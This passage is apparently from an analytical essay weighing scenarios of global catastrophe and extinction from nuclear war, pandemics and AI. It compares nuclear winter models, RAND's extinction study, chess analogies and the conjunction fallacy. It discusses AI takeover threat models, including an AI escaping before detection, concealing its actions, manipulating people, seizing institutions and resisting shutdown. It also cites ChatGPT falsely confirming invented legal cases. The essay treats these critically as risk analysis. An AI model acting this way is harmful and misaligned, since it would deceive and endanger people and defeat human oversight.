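The evidence that people overlook AI errors is older and more mundane. Willis and colleagues recall the lawyer who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that they were. Psychologists were studying this tendency to trust automated systems too much, especially in aviation, long before chatbots existed. The tendency makes passive loss of control easier to believe in, since it doesn't require an AI that deceives people.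 But a judge caught the lawyer's mistake, whereas a catastrophe requires errors that nobody catches or that people catch but can't correct.

### How it spreads

Infection is the best understood way for a disaster to spread, and people have watched it happen in every pandemic. Nuclear war spreads harm in a more complicated way. The explosions kill people nearby and radioactive fallout kills more downwind, but the rest of the world is in danger mainly from the smoke of burning cities. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that there is no rain to remove soot that rises above the clouds into the stratosphere, so it stays up for years, spreads around the globe and absorbs sunlight before it reaches the ground. The ground cools in what scientists call a nuclear winter, harvests fail, and people starve in countries that had nothing to do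 with the war.

Scientists have observed parts of the route to nuclear winter at a small scale. Forest fires in Canada in 2017 and in Australia in 2019 and 2020 put smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it, lifted it higher and kept it there for months. The smoke contained at most 20,000 tonnes of soot each time, and the smallest nuclear winter scenarios involve about 250 times as much.

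AI could spread through computer networks, but most of the scenarios also require people to hand over decisions to it, which they have begun to do. The Federation of American Scientists describes AI entering biological research, cyber operations and military decision-making. Kristensen and Korda write that AI clearly contributes to many of the systems that command and control nuclear forces. They add that analysts assume its main role there is in support work, such as maintenance and training simulators, rather than targeting or launch authority. Secrecy makes this assumption hard to check.

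Doing an institution's work is very different from having power over it. No AI system has yet kept control of a government, an army or a large company against the wishes of the people running it. The nearest precedents are accidents with automation. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in a day because of a fault in its new trading software. Willis and colleagues use the case to suggest how AI might damage markets faster than people can correct it. The case is a fair illustration of speed, but it doesn't show software resisting human control.

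### Modelling the damage: the nuclear winter dispute

In the 2022 estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, Xia and colleagues expect a nuclear war between the United States and Russia to kill five billion people or more, mostly through famine. In their scenario, 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each kill 360 million people directly and put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Within three or four years, the world's main crops provide about 90% fewer calories. Hunger kills roughly 15 times as many people as the weapons do. The calculation used the 2010 population, so the same death rate would now mean well over six billion deaths.

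The famine estimate depends on what survivors do as well as on the weather, and climate models can't test assumptions about trade and politics. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food. They estimated that a smaller war, producing 47 million tonnes of soot, would leave about 2.5 billion people without food even if farmers diverted half of their animals' grain to people. There would be enough for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing at home and shared food fairly across the world, though that much cooperation is unlikely after a nuclear war.

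*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), by Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, found far milder effects. They simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each detonate fifty 15-kiloton weapons. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed in the lower atmosphere, where weather occurs. Cooling was slight and statistically detectable only for the first five years, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

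This result and the figure of five billion are about very different wars, though people often compare them. The American–Russian war that Xia and colleagues modelled has nearly 300 times the explosive power of the one that Reisner and colleagues modelled at Los Alamos. Reisner and colleagues mainly challenged the method researchers use to estimate how much soot reaches the stratosphere. They did not model a larger war, but if they are right, estimates for larger wars may be too high as well.

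A fairer comparison is with an earlier study by Mills and colleagues, who modelled the same hundred weapons and predicted the coldest average temperatures in a thousand years. The atmospheric scientist G. D. Hess compares the two studies in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) and shows that both groups used the same climate model. Mills and colleagues started with five million tonnes of soot already 9 to 13.5 kilometres up, while Reisner and colleagues simulated the fires to work out how high the soot would rise. When Reisner's group started with five million tonnes at the height Mills and colleagues had chosen, they got cooling much like that in the earlier studies. The groups therefore agree about what soot at that height would do to the climate, but disagree about whether burning cities would put it there.

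The main question is whether the cities would burn in a firestorm, in which many fires merge into one column of rising air. Experience from the Second World War suggests that this takes at least four grams of fuel per square centimetre, light winds, and half the buildings in the area alight at once. Reisner and colleagues used a generic suburb of Atlanta, Georgia, as their target because they had good data for it and, as employees of a weapons laboratory, were reluctant to simulate an attack on a foreign city. Alan Robock, a leading researcher on nuclear winter, and his colleagues calculated that the area a bomb would burn there contained only 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimetre, less than a twentieth of what a firestorm needs and under a tenth of the amount in any of the Indian and Pakistani urban areas in the earlier studies.

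In their 2019 *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner and colleagues accepted that their simulation had not produced a firestorm. They ran more simulations, one of them with 72 grams of fuel per square centimetre, and argued that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani city centres because most buildings there are concrete. By Hess's account of their reasoning, the blast knocks the buildings down and the rubble starves the fire of oxygen, leaving a smouldering centre with a ring of flames around it. Reisner and colleagues also pointed out that they had assumed all the burning fuel turned into soot, which is more than a real fire would produce.

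The two sides also disagreed about moisture and how long the fires would burn. Reisner and colleagues assumed dry air. In damp air, water condensing in a smoke plume releases heat, which can carry the smoke higher, but the water can also fall as rain and bring the soot down. Both sides agreed that this needed more research. Robock and colleagues also objected that the simulated fires lasted only 40 minutes, whereas Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo burned for many hours. Reisner and colleagues replied that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere would have left the ground by then.

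The two atomic bombings of cities don't settle the question, since Hiroshima had a firestorm and Nagasaki did not, probably because of its hilly ground. The most authoritative recent review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), doesn't settle it either. The review, which the US Congress commissioned, lists basic facts that are poorly known, including how much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns and how quickly rain removes soot. Its committee did no modelling of its own and concluded that uncertainty builds up at every step from the first explosion to the effects on society.

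The committee also questioned some earlier studies' assumption that countries would fire their entire arsenals, and thought about half was more likely. Its own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, while the estimate of five billion deaths assumes 4,400, more than the world's armed forces had deployed in January 2026. That estimate is therefore best read as what a very large war might do if the firestorm side is right.

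Without the famine, a nuclear war might not meet the forecasting tournament's definition of a global catastrophe, which is the death of a tenth of humanity. That is now about 800 million people, more than twice the number that the weapons kill directly in the largest scenario. Injuries, fallout and the collapse of hospitals and food supplies could make up the difference, but these are harder to predict than the effects of the blast. So the nuclear scenario becomes less certain well before the step to extinction.

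Even so, researchers can measure its least certain steps. They can survey how much fuel a city contains, burn concrete rubble, and track the smoke from large fires. Uncertainty about the scale of a natural pandemic can also be reduced, because each outbreak provides data on how fast a disease spreads and how many of the infected die. No such data would exist for an engineered pandemic.

AI scenarios have no measure comparable to the tonnage of soot in nuclear winter models. Existing models estimate how fast AI will improve, but none converts a level of capability into a number of deaths. This is partly because the subject is new, and partly because a capable system with its own aims would respond to what people did, whereas soot stays in the air or falls according to physics. The damage would depend on how capable the system was compared with the people opposing it, and nobody can yet measure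 that for a system that does not exist.

### AI as a multiplier of the other two threats

AI could also contribute to a catastrophe without anyone losing control of it, by making nuclear war or a pandemic more likely. Willis and colleagues took this possibility more seriously than an AI takeover. They thought it least likely that a badly designed system would launch weapons by itself, and much more likely that AI would help people make a terrible decision. A system might report an attack that was not happening, and leaders might retaliate. Or a government might trust its sensors and AI so much that it tried to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. On pandemics, they worried that AI would give more people access to dangerous knowledge, but stressed that knowledge alone is not enough to make a weapon.

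The Federation of American Scientists sets this out with a formula that security planners often use:

$$\text{risk} = \text{threat} \times \text{vulnerability} \times \text{consequence}$$

Threat covers who might do harm and what they are able to do. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence covers the damage. AI may raise all three at once, by making attackers more capable, adding complicated systems that fail in unexpected ways, and leaving less time to respond. Because risk is the product of the three, modest increases compound. If AI raised each by half, risk would grow by a factor of $1.5^3$, or about 3.4. Nobody has real numbers for the terms, so the formula is useful mainly for checking that nothing has been left out. AI can also lower some of the terms, for example when defenders use it to find weaknesses first.

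AI could cause a catastrophe by making existing dangers such as nuclear war or pandemics worse, and this scenario needs fewer unproven assumptions than an AI takeover. The AI would not have to be superintelligent or have its own goals, and the weapons already exist. But there is still little evidence that AI has made a global catastrophe more likely in practice. In 2024, Willis and colleagues judged that there was not enough evidence to suggest AI's effect on existing dangers would cause a global catastrophe in the period they covered. By 2026, the Federation of American Scientists argued that waiting for definitive evidence could itself be risky, in work funded by the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in AI development.

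A nuclear war that AI helped to start would have the same effects as any other nuclear war, including the disputed famine, and would leave as many survivors. RAND researchers looked in 2025 for a plausible way that AI might cause extinction through nuclear war and found none, according to The Sociable. The multiplier argument is therefore a good reason to worry about AI alongside the other two threats, but it adds little to the case that AI could cause extinction.

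Scenarios in which AI multiplies other threats overlap somewhat with those in which AI takes over. The Federation of American Scientists points out that if oversight of a powerful system is weak enough for people to lose control of it, the system may become a threat in its own right as well as a vulnerability.

### How good the evidence is

In 2024, Willis and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence for six hazards, including AI. The evidence was best for asteroids, because craters record past impacts and astronomers can track the objects that might cause future ones. Supervolcanoes have also left clear traces, but the records are incomplete and nobody can say when or where the next one will erupt. Near-term temperature predictions for climate change are good, but predictions for later decades are much less certain.

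They considered the direct effects of nuclear weapons well understood, and the indirect effects less predictable but still better studied than many other global catastrophic risks. They found strong evidence for natural pandemics but little for other kinds. For AI, they found little empirical evidence about either likelihood or consequences, and little rigorous modelling to compensate.

That ranking supports the view that AI scenarios are weaker than nuclear and pandemic ones. But Willis and colleagues thought deep uncertainty prevented any reliable assessment of whether nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or AI would directly cause global catastrophe or extinction. Even detailed knowledge of nuclear weapons, for example, may not be enough to predict what governments will do with them. Willis and colleagues thought the evidence was good enough to estimate the likelihood of a global catastrophe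 only for asteroids and supervolcanoes.

They were much more dismissive of an AI takeover than of the other AI dangers. They wrote that there was no compelling evidence that one could occur in the next 30 years, and described such scenarios as thought exercises. Thirty years is a long time in this field, and they supported the claim only with an article about AI consciousness and a paper on whether sudden jumps in the abilities of language models are a mirage. Neither is much evidence of what AI will be able to do in the 2050s. The evidence about capabilities and control has also grown since they wrote. Their other objection holds up better. They asked what a highly capable system would have to do to cause a catastrophe, and the experiments of the last two years have not shown this.

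The missing mechanism makes it harder to prepare for an AI catastrophe. Governments can store food in case of a nuclear war and prepare to develop vaccines quickly in case of a pandemic. But Willis and colleagues marked response and recovery as "not applicable" for AI, because they could not say what there would be to recover from. Planners have since begun to work on managing loss-of-control incidents, but mostly ones that people can still contain.

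### From catastrophe to extinction

To cause extinction, a disaster has to reach almost everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers this a very high bar, even for several disasters at once.

A nuclear war fought with existing weapons would almost certainly not cause human extinction. Willis and colleagues calculated what would happen if fifty 15-kiloton weapons hit every city in the world with at least ten million people. On the worst assumptions, less than 165 million tonnes of soot would reach the stratosphere. If only 6% of the soot got that high, as in the Los Alamos simulations, the total would be under 10 million tonnes. The asteroid impact that wiped out most dinosaurs put up between 750 million and 2,500 million tonnes. Striking every city of over a million people could in theory produce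 that much soot, but only if all of them burned as badly as the worst case, which Willis and colleagues considered implausible. Even Robock, who is among the researchers expecting the worst nuclear winters, has said that "we probably couldn't make ourselves go extinct that way." In the famine calculations, Australia could still feed itself after the largest war, though it might have to cope with many refugees.

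Radiation from a nuclear war is also unlikely to kill everyone. Covering all the world's land with lethal fallout would take about 60,000 ground explosions, each with a megaton of fission yield. Stockpiles reached about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, but most had far smaller yields, and fewer than 13,000 warheads remain. Even if lethal fallout did cover all land, people in good shelters might survive. Willis and colleagues concluded that, to cause extinction, somebody would have to design and use nuclear weapons with that aim. Their summary table sounds more alarming than the chapter it summarizes, because it lists extinction through severe ecological damage as a possible consequence of nuclear war.

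The last step is equally weak for natural pandemics, since ÓhÉigeartaigh's review found no credible way for one to cause human extinction. The disease would have to infect nearly everyone and then kill or sterilize an extremely high proportion of them. Disease was a factor in only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. A pandemic seems more plausible as one of several causes, for example if it struck people already weakened by a nuclear winter.

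Opinion on engineered pathogens is much more divided. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one pair of researchers who judged the chance of full extinction from them extremely low, though not zero, and the philosopher Toby Ord, who put it as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised Ord's figure as too high. These estimates are judgements, and ÓhÉigeartaigh does not think robust ones are possible. Engineered pathogens differ from natural ones because a person might intend them to kill all their hosts, which evolution does not favour.

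The last link of the AI story also differs because an AI could act with intent. People on a remote island, in a shelter or with a large store of food may survive a nuclear winter or a pandemic because neither hazard reacts to their precautions. An AI that had already taken over, and had some reason to remove people, could react. If all the earlier links held, extinction would therefore be easier to believe than it is for nuclear war or influenza. The AI story is weakest in the middle, where a misaligned system has to become powerful, but its ending is fairly strong for anyone who accepts that step.

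An adaptive adversary makes the AI scenario weaker as evidence, though. Whatever obstacle a critic names, a defender can reply that a cleverer system would find a way around it. That may be true, but because the same reply is available against every objection, using it doesn't make the scenario more credible. It carries weight only to the extent that there are independent reasons to expect a system that capable. Nuclear strategy is also largely about opponents who anticipate each other's moves, but those opponents want to stay alive, which gives each of them a reason to hold back, and the soot from burned cities would affect people on every side.

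The AI would also need a reason to kill people, and Lifland thought it might well spare them. But if it spared people and permanently controlled them, that would still be an existential catastrophe.

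## Must a scenario say how an AI would defeat humanity?

People who hear that AI might kill everyone usually ask how. In September 2026, after Anthropic researchers said publicly that this could happen within a decade, Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), answered with a list of dangers, such as AI that helps people make weapons, attacks infrastructure, copies itself or resists shutdown. The list has no order of events, and much of it comes with the words "in theory". Some researchers think a more specific answer is neither possible nor necessary. Their argument has five steps:

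1. An AI and humanity want outcomes that cannot both happen.
2. The AI is much better than people at getting what it wants.
3. When one side is so much better, it nearly always wins.
4. The weaker side cannot foresee the winning moves. If it could, it would be just as strong.
5. So if people cannot think of a way for the AI to win, that is no reason to expect it to lose.

Chess is the usual illustration. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could not predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish but could easily predict that it would beat them. The goals in step 1 need not involve feelings. According to a Lawfare review of the book, an AI might have goals in the same sense that a chess program behaves as if it wants to win.

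Yudkowsky explained the reasoning in more detail in a 2008 essay, *Belief in Intelligence*. In his example, a friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict each turn the friend will make, but he is confident that they will arrive. His confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. A reader commented that there is nothing strange about this, since anyone with a thermostat can predict a room's temperature without predicting when the heating will come on. The reader added that people expect the chess champion Garry Kasparov to win because he has a record of winning.

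Step 5 is correct if the other steps are. Failing to imagine an attack is weak evidence of safety, especially for people who have never faced such an opponent. But the argument depends largely on what "better" means in step 2. If it means better at gaining power against human resistance, step 2 already contains the conclusion. If it means better at reasoning, planning and research, which developers can test, then step 3 needs evidence that these skills nearly always decide a struggle for power, which the chess example is meant to provide.

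### How far the chess comparison holds

Chess players have ratings, so it is possible to calculate how much a difference in skill matters. If the stronger player's rating is $d$ points higher, the weaker player can expect to score

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives the program's rating as 3700 and the highest human rating ever as 2882. The difference of 818 points gives an $E$ of about 0.009, so the best human player in history could expect roughly one point from every 110 games. The formula is crude for differences this large, but it is based on a huge number of games played under fixed rules. Nobody has a rating for an AI's skill at taking power, or for humanity's skill at stopping it.

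Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity's position to that of an amateur facing a chess grandmaster, and argued that the details of the fight were beside the point. Chess players start with equal forces, however. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by the blogger titotal, who later criticised the *AI 2027* forecasts, tests how much this matters by removing some of the pieces of the chess engine Stockfish. titotal, rated about 1100, had a calculated chance of one in 1.3 million of winning an equal game, but won nine games out of ten when Stockfish had no queen. When Stockfish was missing two bishops, it won about half the games. When it was missing only a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win one, and when it was missing only a knight, titotal lost every time.

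titotal won by avoiding blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. On the usual scale, titotal began with 39 points' worth of pieces to Stockfish's 30. Once both sides had lost their bishops and knights, the count was 27 to 18, so titotal's lead had grown from 30% to 50% and Stockfish had fewer pieces to set traps with. Miles's reasoning would have led us to expect Stockfish to win here too.

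However, Stockfish isn't designed to play with missing pieces, whereas LeelaKnightOdds is tuned to start without a knight. The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (May 2025) reported that LeelaKnightOdds beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, 14–2 in a series of fast online games. titotal had found an earlier case in which a grandmaster won 80% of games against another program with the same handicap. Fast games favour computers, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a material advantage that was enough to beat one program was far from enough against another that had been adapted to overcome it.

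titotal admits that the experiment says very little about how large an advantage people would need against a real AI. Secrecy, betrayal and new technology would all favour the cleverer side. On the other hand, an AI that people discovered early could face all the world's armies while still depending on humans for its electricity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a smart AI would escape before anyone knew there was a problem. That assumes it is already very capable before anyone examines it closely. People might also become suspicious in time and lose anyway, as they do in *AI 2027*. No chess player hands over a queen during the game, but governments and companies in that story do something similar, and it doesn't take a brilliant plan to make them.

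The journalist Timothy B. Lee lists further differences in *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, published in Understanding AI. Chess players can see the whole board, whereas a general doesn't know where all the enemy's forces are. The rules of chess are also simple enough for a computer to look many moves ahead. Lee also points out that physicists such as Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped the Allies win the Second World War without gaining much political power. Their ideas were useless without a government's resources, and the politicians who controlled those resources stayed in charge.

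Lee thinks that biology, wars and elections are too complicated for anyone to predict without experiments, which take time. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point, that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the specific results of evolution. They reply that a more intelligent system learns more from each experiment and can run experiments faster. Both claims are plausible, but nobody has measured how much time the extra intelligence would save, and the amount probably differs a lot between writing software and building a factory.

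Lee's most interesting objection is that a human can break about even against a chess program by running a second copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. So he thinks the danger depends on whether the best AI would be much smarter than people advised by the second-best AI. This is a good answer to stories with a single AI far ahead of all others. It is less reassuring if companies train their systems in similar ways, because the adviser might then have the same fault as the attacker, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

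Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, also expect people to have AI on their side. They argue that superior strategy might matter less outside chess because large social systems are so chaotic that, beyond a certain point, nobody can predict them better than a simple rule of thumb does. They cite Swedish men's scores in army entrance tests. The heads of large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2, yet the company heads earned three times as much as the doctors. This suggests that running an organisation takes more than reasoning ability. But the figures only compare people with other people, and the gap between people and a superintelligence might be much larger.

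Part of their argument is also out of date. They wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, had achieved little outside games, but developers now use it to train agents for programming and other long tasks. The point about chaos doesn't depend on that claim, but it does assume that a takeover needs an elaborate plan made in advance. Yudkowsky's friend doesn't have to predict the traffic on the way to the airport, because a good driver can change the route at any junction.

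An AI might also win despite obvious weaknesses. Stockfish misjudges some blocked positions that a beginner can see are drawn, yet it still beats every human player. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that even AIs no cleverer than people could win if there were enough of them and they came to rival human civilisation in resources. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. This version is easier to examine than the chess argument because people can estimate the quantities it depends on, such as the number of AI copies and the resources they control.

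### Whether a vague warning tells anyone what to do

A government can't learn what to protect from an argument that AI would win somehow, even if the argument is sound. Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar, both at the Australian National University, criticise the literature on loss of control for this reason in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025). Lazar was also a critic of the 2023 extinction statement. Dubber and Lazar think AI safety researchers have concentrated on showing that disaster is conceivable and have offered little "action-relevant guidance". Even the more recent papers they cite don't explain how a possible clash between a superintelligence and human interests would lead to large-scale damage. They also object to multiplying the probabilities of uncertain steps, and fear that such arguments encourage governments to wait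 for clearer signs of danger.

They instead describe a more specific danger, in which a state builds AI that carries out cyberattacks on its own and then loses control of it. A rogue tank soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software needs neither and can copy itself. The scenario doesn't require superintelligence, and it leads to practical advice. Governments should keep such systems away from criminals and proxy forces, fund research into disabling them, and make sure people can run power and water supplies by hand.

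One reply is that the abstract argument does guide action. Dubber and Lazar themselves report Bostrom's conclusion that strong controls must be in place before anyone creates a superintelligence. That matters a great deal to a company deciding what to train or a government deciding what to allow, though it doesn't help the manager of a power station. Defenders of the chess argument can add that if one route is blocked, a clever opponent may choose another. But some precautions work against many routes, and a water supply that people can run by hand is also useful after an ordinary cyberattack or a storm.

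Dubber and Lazar's scenario is also easier to specify because it ends in a smaller disaster. They take their definition of catastrophe from the legal scholar Richard Posner and put the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed roughly 230,000 people (less than 0.01% of humanity), near the bottom of the scale. They explain in fair detail how AI could cause widespread damage, but not how this could lead to extinction or a permanent loss of control over society.

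In 2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous system of this kind, and they considered reliable planning over a whole operation the main capability still missing. By September 2026, Axios had mentioned recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Their warning has therefore held up well so far, which gives some support for starting a scenario from existing technology.

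### RAND's search for a method

In their 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers tried to work out how an AI might cause human extinction. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, writes in Scientific American that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. Sceptical forecasters have similar doubts about whether anything could kill everyone. The team examined only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would want to, and did not count disasters that left survivors able to rebuild the population.

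They examined three routes. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion on each.

| Route | Main obstacles | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Too few warheads to reach everyone, and a nuclear winter that some people would survive | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pandemic | Isolated communities, and the AI's own need for people to maintain it | Unclear whether it is a likely extinction risk, but impossible to rule out |
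| Deliberate overheating of the planet | Industrial production on a huge scale, hidden from international monitoring | A true extinction threat, but unclear what AI would contribute |

This test is demanding. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. An AI would therefore have to find and kill communities that had cut themselves off, while the power stations and data centres it depended on were losing their staff.

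The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The attempt would fail without all four, but Vermeer thought it plausible that somebody could build an AI with all of them, perhaps unintentionally. He opposed shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He recommended reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting powerful greenhouse gases, watching for new diseases and investing in AI safety research. These recommendations support Dubber and Lazar's view that studying particular routes produces useful advice.

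The study is somewhat reassuring, but less so than readers have often thought. The team called the overheating route "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". Its conclusion that extinction was implausible unless somebody intended it applies only to the three routes it examined. It doesn't rule out an AI that is indifferent to people and gradually uses up or destroys what they need to live.

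The nuclear result is a good objection to the claim that methods don't matter, because an attacker can't make up for too few warheads by being cleverer. Similarly, no chess player can force checkmate with only a king, and the opponent can know this without foreseeing any moves. But each such limit applies to only one method, and according to the study, a capable attacker might combine several.

### Control first and extinction later

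The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit in Amsterdam, replied that RAND had set the wrong test. It saw no reason for a future AI to confine itself to three routes chosen by much less intelligent people. Its main objection was that those who seize power rarely do so by killing all their new subjects. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants. The Observatory argued that an AI could gain control in a similar way, or by manipulating people and paying them to work for it. If the AI later wanted people dead, it could use any method and take as long as it liked.

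The Rotterdam example shows that a population may give in long before it faces extinction, but not that the defeat will last. The Dutch regained their country in 1945 because foreign armies drove out the occupiers. An AI that controlled the whole world would face no foreign armies, but gaining that control would be much harder than occupying one small country.

Still, gaining control first would remove much of the difficulty RAND found. An AI that already ran the world's main institutions would have access to the physical systems, could order people to help, and would have little need to hide. Of RAND's four requirements, only the objective and the ability to manage without people would remain.

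In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Lee, the journalist who criticised the chess comparison, debate when the last of these might be possible. Cotra defines "self-sufficient AI" as systems that could keep themselves running and growing in number if every human died. She thinks such AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

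Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about the physical world. Cotra thinks software limits humanoid robots more than hardware does, and AI is improving quickly. Lee thinks robot hands are still far worse than human ones, and that a robot needing frequent repairs can't replace a worker whose body lasts for decades. He also doubts that an AI would have all the knowledge it needed. He thinks that if all the semiconductor industry's employees disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have good financial reasons to train AI on this kind of work, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could learn the rest by trial and error.

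Lee and Cotra disagree less about a less demanding scenario, in which an AI makes all the important decisions and directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He thinks it would take perhaps tens of millions of workers, while Cotra suggests it might take only thousands. So there could be a long period in which an AI could rule people but would have to keep many of them alive.

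RAND has shown that killing everyone by the routes it examined would be very difficult. The Observatory has shown that we can infer little from this about whether people could permanently lose control. Neither has shown how an AI would gain that control, which is the step that most needs evidence. The Observatory concedes that its own account is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

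### Why so few people wrote down the details

*Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on AI risk from the science blog Nintil, notes that researchers had written little about the specific scenarios that lead to catastrophe. They had written far more about when powerful AI might arrive and why it might be hard to control, and often simply asserted that it would then defeat humanity.

Before *AI 2027* appeared, Paul Christiano suggested several reasons why people rarely write concrete scenarios, although he wrote two slower ones himself. Anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, so authors doubt that it is useful and write something more abstract. A reader with the right background will probably spot a mistake, which demoralises the author and gives critics an excuse to dismiss the underlying view. A good scenario also takes a long time to write, and it isn't obvious what anyone will do with it.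 Finally, many of the people most interested in the distant future expected AI to improve so suddenly that there was little to describe between its arrival and the outcome.

These reasons for not writing scenarios are understandable, but they aren't evidence that scenarios are useless. Even a scenario that turns out to be wrong gives critics something to check, which was one of Lifland's reasons for helping to write *AI 2027*.

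Another reason to leave out detail is that it might help someone cause harm. Some people in these debates say they have thought of plausible ways for the world to end but keep them private, in case publication makes them more likely. Others answer that any government or company able to carry out such a plan has probably thought of it already, and that public discussion could lead to better laws. The first argument may hold for a large government, but it is less convincing for a small group that has the motive and lacks only the idea. Dubber and Lazar ask researchers to weigh the risks before publishing powerful cyber tools, and to share some work only with trusted partners.

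This caution makes a scenario less persuasive, since readers can't assess a plan that the author refuses to describe. Confidential review by experts would help, though the public would have to trust the reviewers. But most of the disputed steps don't require secrecy. An author can explain why a company would keep using an AI that its staff distrusted, or how officials would come to depend on its advice, without explaining how to make a weapon. *AI 2027* describes those steps at length and the killing only very briefly.

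## Does more detail make a scenario more convincing than it should be?

A more detailed scenario gives critics more to check, but it is also less likely to come true exactly as written. This follows from the conjunction rule, one of the simplest laws of probability. For any two events $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which $B$ happens. The rule holds whether or not the events are connected. A month-by-month story of an AI takeover can therefore never be more probable than the bare claim that AI takes over somehow. Readers often feel the opposite, and psychologists have spent decades working out why.

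### How a cause makes an event seem likelier

The classic experiments are in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Their best-known example is Linda, a fictional 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. In one version, 85% of respondents thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

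Their experiments on forecasts are closer to the present question. In July 1982 they surveyed 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same diplomatic break. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the break. Adding a second event should have lowered the estimate, but the second group's estimate was more than three times as high.

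They found a smaller effect of the same kind when forecasters rated a 30% fall in American oil consumption as more likely if the question also mentioned a dramatic rise in oil prices. Students estimated a 2.2% chance of a North American flood that drowned over 1,000 people, but a 3.1% chance of such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect would be if its cause occurred than how likely both are. An invasion of Poland might well have led to a diplomatic break, so people raise their estimate of both happening, even though the invasion itself was unlikely. They tested this explanation by asking 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey. 58% thought it more likely that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29% when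 the question combined one man's heart attack with another man's age, which couldn't explain it.

Adding a motive can have a similar effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked the police's possible conclusions by likelihood. Only 23% ranked "killed one of his employees" above "is a drug addict", but 50% did so when the statement added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive helped most when it was reasonable, fairly likely and not obvious beforehand. Good AI scenarios supply many explanations of this kind. For example, a company's decision to keep using an AI that its own safety team distrusts makes more sense once readers learn that a Chinese rival is two months behind.

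No forecaster in Istanbul saw both questions, though, so none contradicted themselves. Mentioning the invasion may have reminded some of them of a route to a diplomatic break that they would otherwise have overlooked. If so, the estimate for the break alone was too low. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was further from the truth.

A concrete scenario can therefore be both informative and misleading. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome was feasible, but could be "highly misleading" as the main way to estimate its probability. In his essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky applied their result to futurists and asked readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction. Consistent with this, he and Soares offered the details of their Sable story only as an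 illustration.

### Imagining an outcome and listing its causes

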